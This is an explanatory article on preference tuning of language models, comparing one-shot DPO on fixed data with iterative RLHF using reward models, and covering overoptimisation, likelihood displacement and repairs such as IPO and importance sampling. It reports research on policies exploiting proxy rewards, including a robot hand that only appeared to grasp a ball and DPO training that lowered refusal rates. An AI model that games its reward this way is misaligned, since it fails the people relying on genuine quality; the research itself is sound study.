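# One-shot preference optimisation on fixed data versus iterative training with a reward model: overfitting and retraining the reward model

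## Which training methods are being compared?

In preference tuning, developers adjust a language model toward the responses that people prefer. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The data are comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often find this easier than writing a good answer, which helped the method become popular.

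Developers use such comparisons in two main ways. They can optimise the language model once, directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Or they can train a second model to score responses, then repeatedly have the language model generate new responses and train it on those that score well. The scoring model may stay frozen throughout, or the developers may retrain it as the language model changes. Both methods can start from the same comparisons and in theory have the same optimum, so it isn't obvious in advance that the choice between them should matter.

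### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and in reinforcement learning terms it is called a *policy*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe before proposing a shortcut. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy writes two responses to each prompt, and human labellers choose between them. Each choice gives a preference pair, made up of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose").

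Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap counts: add ten to the reward of every response to a prompt and no prediction changes. (This looks like a nuisance, but the shortcut below depends on it.)

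A *reward model* estimates the hidden reward. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training fits its score $r_\phi$ by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The resulting score is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for human judgement, and it can be wrong.

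### The objective that both routes share

The next step is to find a policy whose responses score well, though not at any price. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

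Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally the SFT policy. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) give an example of what happens without the penalty, where a policy that maximises only a safety reward tends to avoid answering at all.

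The objective has an exact solution. Write

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is just the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve the first equation for $r$, put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes

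$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
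|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to 2.79, which is $Z$, and dividing the column by $Z$ gives the fifth. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 with a penalty of 0.32 nats, so the objective rises from 0.70 to 1.03. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but its penalty of 1.61 nats would reduce the objective to 0.39, which is lower than with no training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 changes the optimal probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

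Nobody can compute $Z$ for real text, because the sum runs over every response the model could write. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of those that score well, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

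### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the shortcut, and it works by reading the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the last column of the table gives the first term. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.03, to each value recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

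The unknown $Z$ is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both of them contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The two $Z$ terms cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, insert the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

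$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by a log-ratio of probabilities. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is therefore called the *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form for some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

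Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that is larger the more the implicit reward favours $y_l$ over $y_w$. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the implicit reward of $y_w$ is 2 points higher than that of $y_l$, the weight drops to 0.12.

DPO generates no responses during training. Each preference pair needs four log-probabilities, and the two from the reference policy stay the same throughout, so DPO takes less compute than RLHF and is easier to run. The derivation that shows the two methods are equivalent applies only to their optimum and assumes a policy that can represent any distribution. It does not show what a real network will learn from a finite set of pairs.

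### Selecting the best of n

An even simpler way to use a reward model is to sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls this best-of-n sampling, also known as rejection sampling or reranking. Sampling alone does not change the policy's weights. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, developers train the policy on the selected responses so that it learns to produce similar ones on the first attempt. They can then repeat the procedure with the new policy.

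Selection moves the distribution of responses, and the size of the move has a neat formula. Rank everything the policy might write from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary sample lands anywhere on the scale with equal chance. The best of $n$ samples lands at position $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$, this comes to

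$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}\log u \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 4$ that is 0.64 nats, and for $n = 16$ it is 1.84. This value grows very slowly with $n$, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which much of the literature treats as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, the model has two equally likely responses, so the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The same happens with the three responses in the table above, where the divergence is 0.56 nats for best-of-4 and 1.47 for best-of-16, and can never exceed the 1.61 nats of always answering C. For long texts the formula is usually close, because each response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears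 twice among the $n$ samples. The paper also gives an upper bound of $n/(n+1)$ on how often the selected response beats an ordinary sample, as judged by the same reward, which is 80% for $n = 4$ and 94% for $n = 16$.

### What stays fixed and what changes

For understanding overfitting, it is more useful to compare training methods by what developers renew during training than by algorithm, although DPO, PPO and rejection sampling are often compared as algorithms. Developers can independently renew the responses, the model that labels them, and the reference policy.

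Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, vary how often the model that generates the responses is updated. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains with DPO, and the generator receives the latest weights every $s$ training steps. They tested $s = 1$, where every response comes from the newest policy; values of 5, 10 and 100; and infinite $s$, where the model generates all the responses before training begins. The same open-source reward model ranked the responses to open-ended prompts at every setting. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolate the effect of the responses more strictly by giving two training runs the same loss function and changing only where the responses come from.

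New responses need labels, and a reward model can supply them without any new human judgement. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes how iterative DPO typically works. Developers first fit a preference model on the original comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt in a new share of the prompts. The developers use the preference model to select the pair with the clearest predicted winner and loser for each prompt, then train the policy on those pairs with DPO. They don't retrain the preference model between rounds, so the labels for new responses still depend on the original comparisons.

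The alternative is to collect new preferences during training, from people or a substitute for them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out iterated RLHF as an algorithm. Each round begins with new comparisons between responses from the latest policy. The developers train a new reward model on them, then optimise the policy against it. Unlike in a single round, they must also choose whether to keep the old comparisons, whether to average the new reward model with its predecessors, and whether to restart from the SFT policy or continue from the latest one. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm without separate rounds. It collects choices on 64 prompts, updates the reward model and then the policy, and moves on to the next 64.

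Xiong and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the same reference policy in every round, the original policy, and they note that a similar method by Tran and colleagues measures it from the previous round's policy. If the reward function stays the same but the reference policy is updated each round, the exponential weights multiply. After $k$ rounds, the optimum is the original policy weighted by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, which is equivalent to a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two such rounds with $\beta = 1$ give the three responses above probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as one round with $\beta = 0.5$. After enough rounds, the penalty hardly restrains the total movement. Xiong and colleagues accordingly say that the method of Tran and colleagues resembles one that optimises the reward with no penalty.

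Training can also update the reference policy without new data. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes variants of DPO that update the reference policy during training, either slightly at every step or by replacing it completely at regular intervals.

Four regimes come out of this.

| Regime | Responses | Labels | Reference policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-data DPO | Fixed before training | Fixed before training; no separate reward model | Usually the SFT policy | Rafailov and colleagues |
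| Fresh responses, frozen reward model | New every round or every step | From a reward model trained once | The original policy, or a more recent one | Iterative DPO in Zhang and colleagues; rejection-sampling fine-tuning; single-round RLHF |
| Reward model retrained between rounds | New every round | New comparisons each round, used to train a new reward model | The SFT policy, or the policy that starts the round | Iterated RLHF in Wolf and colleagues |
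| Reward model updated throughout training | New every batch | New comparisons in every batch, used to adjust the reward model | A moving average of recent policies | Asghari and colleagues |

The last two rows are forms of *co-updating*, in which the reward model changes along with the policy. Some methods don't match any single row. In one, people label fresh responses and DPO trains the policy on their choices, without a reward model. In another, called "self-rewarding" training, the language model ranks its own responses, so the labeller changes whenever the policy does, with no new human judgement to keep it stable.

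Papers use the words "offline" and "online" inconsistently. Tang and colleagues call an algorithm online if it samples responses from the current policy, even though its reward model never changes. Asghari and colleagues call nearly the same arrangement "offline RLHF", because all the human choices are collected before the policy starts to train. The survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, classes PPO, iterative DPO and fine-tuning on top-ranked samples as online methods. A claim that "online beats offline" can therefore be about where the responses come from or about when the human labels are collected.

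### Overoptimisation and how to measure it

All four regimes train on a proxy for what people want, either a learned reward or a finite set of past choices. *Overoptimisation* is further training that raises the proxy reward, or lowers the preference loss, while true quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Ordinary overfitting is a special case of overoptimisation in which the proxy is performance on the training examples.

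The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which applied it to separate reward models. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to DPO by tracking how response quality, as judged by GPT-4, changes as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

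Researchers can detect overoptimisation only if they know the true quality of responses at many points during training. Human judgements are too expensive for this, especially because the differences are often small and take many labels to detect. Gao and colleagues instead used a simulation that most later experiments copy. They treated a large reward model's score as the truth and used this *gold reward model* to label pairs of responses, as a person would. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels and optimised the policy against a proxy, with no access to the gold score. Then they scored the resulting responses with both models and plotted the two scores against KL divergence, which produced the overoptimisation curves the paper is known for.

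The gold model in that study had 6 billion parameters, the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion, and the main policy 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for validation. Later studies changed the parts but kept the plan:

| Study | Gold model | Proxy reward model | Policy | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 1.2B, with some runs at 6B | Gold score |
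| Tang and colleagues | 11B | 770M | 770M | Win rate against a policy trained on the gold model itself |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B | 70M and 160M | 410M | Gold score, over four rounds of 1,000 instructions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Built from the same SFT model as the policy | 1.4B and 2.8B | Win rate against the SFT policy |
| Asghari and colleagues | Based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Built from the same 9B model as the policy | 9B | Win rate against the SFT policy |

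The win rates in the last column can't be compared across studies because the baselines differ. A 50% win rate against an SFT policy means no improvement, while the same rate against the baseline of Tang and colleagues means matching a policy trained on the ground truth.

Labelling differs too. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the margin, because they had tried random labels and found the results noisier. Asghari and colleagues drew each choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so near-ties could go either way, as they presumably do with people. They made the gold model much larger than the other models so that its choices would be more complex than anything the policy or the proxy can represent, since human choices may well be.

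Gao and colleagues list the main weaknesses of their simulation. The simulation captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Labellers sometimes pick a response that only looks right; in an earlier robotics experiment, a simulated hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The simulation can't reproduce such mistakes because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. The other weakness is that reward models resemble one another. In their study the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and a related model may well be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person would be. If so, both weaknesses would tend to make experiments of this design understate how far a learned reward can drift from human judgement.

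## Why does direct preference optimisation on a fixed dataset stop improving?

When DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, the policy's responses usually improve at first, then level off or get worse, sometimes before the first pass through the dataset is complete. A decline that early can't come from memorising repeated examples. The loss function is a better explanation. A pair has less effect once the policy separates its preferred and rejected responses, the loss does not constrain responses outside the dataset, and training often makes even the preferred responses less likely.

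### How quality changes during a run

The most detailed evidence is the 2024 overoptimisation study by Rafailov and colleagues. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using three different losses. All three depend only on the *margin*, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

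$$m = \beta\Delta, \qquad \Delta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is flat once the margin reaches 1. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared error, which penalises margins above or below its target. The 63 runs cover seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of loss and model size, and each run lasts one epoch (one pass through the data). GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

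For all three losses, the summaries' win rate first rises and then falls as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows. The runs with a small $\beta$, which lets the policy move far from the reference, did best after about 25% of the epoch and then declined while the KL divergence kept rising. With a batch size of 128, an epoch is about 720 steps, so the peak comes around step 180, soon after the learning rate finishes its 150-step warm-up. By then the policy has trained on about 23,000 pairs, once each.

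Model size mattered a lot. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference policy, wrote the worst summaries and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, it is

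$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data therefore support a hump more than they support this particular formula. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across runs is also more reliable than any comparison between two of them.

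Part of the decline comes from DPO's known tendency to amplify a preference for long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and in runs that stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference policy. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but quality still declined, and may have declined more than without the penalty.

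They also found that the usual training statistics don't show when the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, classification accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more useful for finding the peak. A developer therefore has to generate responses at several checkpoints and have them judged.

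These were small models even in 2024. The same study found similar curves for DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B for two epochs on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. So the early peak also occurs in models other than Pythia. It is less clear whether it matters as much in very large models, since the decline was already milder at 6.9B than at 1B.

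### Pairs lose influence once the policy separates them

As a pair's margin $m$ grows, its weight in the DPO update, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks, falling to 0.007 at a margin of 5. If training on a single pair raises its margin at a rate equal to this weight, going from zero to a margin of $m$ takes $m + e^m - 1$ units of time. Reaching 2 takes about 8 units, and going from 2 to 5 takes another 144.

The degree of this saturation varies between runs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks the weight on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples, for four model architectures and two datasets. It proposes a gate that modifies the gradient. The gate delayed saturation most clearly where ordinary DPO saturated heavily, and its effects were unreliable in settings with little saturation.

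The most useful pairs also change as the policy changes. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranks 4,134 reasoning pairs by the usefulness of their gradients at steps 50, 150 and 250. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints is below 0.5, so picking the best pairs once, before training, can't work for long.

Saturation can explain a plateau, but not a decline. It also does not keep the policy near the reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models a single pair and assumes that training on it effectively ends when the slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ drops below some threshold $\tau$. This happens at

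$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

With a threshold of 0.001, the pair's updates become negligible at a gap of 12 nats when $\beta = 0.5$, 46 nats when $\beta = 0.1$, and 220 nats when $\beta = 0.01$. A gap of 46 nats means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about $10^{20}$. (If $\beta$ is below twice the threshold, the updates are negligible from the start.) Real runs stop well short of these gaps, but the formula shows that saturation only weakly limits how far training widens the gap.

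The loss also has no natural stopping point when the labels contain no disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue for replacing DPO with IPO on these grounds in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. With many labels for that pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A typical dataset has only one label per pair, however, so the preference looks certain. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. One time in five, the single label favours B, and training pushes just as hard towards the response that most people like less.

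A real network is less extreme than this. It uses the same weights for every pair, so contradictory labels on similar pairs partly cancel, and developers stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that the reward model in ordinary RLHF gives some protection, because in practice it underfits and so never assigns the infinite rewards implied by preferences with probability 1.

They trace the problem to how the standard objective values preferences. In their general form, the policy maximises

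$$\mathbb{E}\,\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from the policy that produced the data, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 51% then adds 0.04 to the objective, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At certainty the value is infinite, which no finite penalty can offset. IPO uses the probability itself, so both improvements add 0.01. Its loss on a dataset is

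$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is a gap of 5 nats between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and its gradient reverses if the gap grows larger. At the same gap, DPO has a margin of only 0.5 and a gradient weight of 0.38, so it keeps widening the gap.

When two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, DPO moves toward giving the winner all the probability at any $\beta$, while the IPO optimum gives it 51% when $\beta$ is 10, 62% when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with three possible actions on three consistent labels for 18,000 steps. DPO always ended up choosing the top action, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. In the language-model runs of Rafailov and colleagues,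 IPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same $\beta$ and overoptimised less, but it still overoptimised in the smaller models.

One reason is that a target for the gap controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this ratio can stay close to the reference policy's while the policy as a whole moves far from it.

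### The loss does not constrain unlisted responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the only label says that A is better than B.

| | A | B | C | Gap $\Delta$ between A and B | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Policy 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.31 |

Policies 1 and 2 both make A five times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. But policy 2 almost always gives response C, which is in none of the comparisons. The KL penalty in the original RLHF objective differs between the two policies. The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty. Its derivation builds the penalty into the optimum, but a dataset that omits most responses doesn't determine that optimum.

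Rafailov and colleagues put this in terms of linear algebra. They take a vector that holds $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every possible prompt and response. Each preference pair is a row of a matrix $Q$, with $+1$ at the preferred response, $-1$ at the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. The loss depends on the vector only through its product with $Q$, so adding any vector $u$ with $Qu = 0$ leaves the loss unchanged. Such vectors make up the *null space* of $Q$, which is very large because there are far more possible responses than pairs. To prove the result, Rafailov and colleagues pick a $u$ that lowers the log-probability of some listed responses, then raise the probability of an unlisted response until the probabilities sum to one again. This gives infinitely many policies with the same minimal loss, some of which assign high probability to responses outside the dataset.

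Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this, but so do (0.005, 0.005, 0.99), and in the limit all the probability can go to $y_3$. The contradictory labels give the loss a definite minimum, which a single consistent label would not, but the table above shows that probabilities can vary in the same way without changing the loss even when the labels are consistent.

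The argument shows only which policies the loss permits. Training starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient, so the network's architecture and the optimiser help determine which of the equivalent policies it reaches. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chooses a path through a tree, with three options at each step. They fine-tuned the network on three example paths and then trained it on a single preference. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and repeated DPO runs distributed the probability quite differently. Because the experiment deliberately used extremely little preference data, it gives little indication of how much probability would move outside the data when training on 92,000 pairs.

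*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a policy that minimises a DPO-type loss and improves on prompts where the reference policy is bad must get worse on some prompts where the reference is already good. When the policy equals the reference, the implicit reward is zero, which amounts to predicting that people choose at random, so any consistent preference pulls the policy away from the reference. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and the reference policy already answers A 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the odds by four and ends up answering A 94% of the time. This is harmful if the ideal policy reproduces the spread of human preferences, as the paper assumes here. If the aim is a higher average reward, it is the intended result, and RLHF with a perfect reward model would do the same. The example is therefore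 an objection to the objective that DPO shares with RLHF more than to DPO itself.

### When preferred responses become less likely

Policy 2 in the table reduces the probability of the preferred response from 0.50 to 0.05. The same thing happens in real training, where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens as intended, but both become less likely.

Some decline in the likelihood of the preferred responses is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on these responses before running DPO, so they resemble samples from the reference policy. For such samples, Rafailov and colleagues note, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is approximately $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which falls below zero whenever the policy moves away from the reference. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, even the optimal policy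 lowers the log-probability of the reference policy's own samples by an average of 0.33. In the Pythia runs, the win rate first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after their likelihood had dropped much further.

The harm depends on where the probability goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect *likelihood displacement* and study it in the simplest setting possible. The model reads a statement and says whether it agrees, using a single token (a word or piece of a word). They ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one preferred and one rejected token. These are averages over ten prompts, taken where the drop was largest:

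| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The drop in the third row is the largest but does no harm, because the answer still means yes. In the other rows, some of the probability goes to tokens with the opposite meaning because the preferred and rejected tokens were similar.

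A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose No is preferred to Never, and the token vectors are (1, 0) for No, (1.2, 1) for Never and (−1, 0) for Yes. The hidden vector then moves in the direction (−0.2, −1), and one step changes the score of No by −0.2, of Never by −1.24 and of Yes by +0.2. The loss depends only on how much No gains on Never, so it falls even though Yes has gained on both. Yes gains because No and Never have similar first components, which mostly cancel in the subtraction and leave a small negative value that points toward Yes.

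For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over all the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score should mean a larger drop in the probability of the preferred responses. To test this, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs chosen at five levels of the score. In every model, groups with higher scores had larger drops. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. Earlier work had suggested that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other would predict the drops, but it did not.

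The most worrying result is that safety training with DPO can make models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request and used DPO to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models themselves generated all the responses, so sampling fresh responses does not prevent the problem if the pairs are too alike.

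Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores reversed the effect and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Razin and colleagues think the displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, still describes falling likelihoods as a systematic effect of DPO and most related losses, and says they often lead to worse outputs.

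### Repairs that keep the data fixed

If the loss is at fault, a better loss might get more out of the same pairs. Nguyen and colleagues start from an approximation of the DPO loss near the reference policy:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\Delta^2$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the squared term limits how much it widens. When the responses come from the current policy, the squared term has, on average, the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant. When they come from the reference policy, the gradients stop matching as the current policy moves away from the reference, and the squared term can instead push probability toward responses outside the data.

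Their repair is *importance sampling*, which reweights old samples to imitate samples from the current policy. Each pair's loss gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

with a cap to prevent a few pairs from dominating. If both responses have dropped to a tenth of their original probability, the pair counts for a hundredth as much. Fewer and fewer pairs have any effect as training goes on, so the method works much like automatic early stopping. In the summary experiment at a $\beta$ of 0.01, the policy stopped moving at about 30 nats from the reference and its win rate held steady through the second epoch, while that of ordinary DPO declined.

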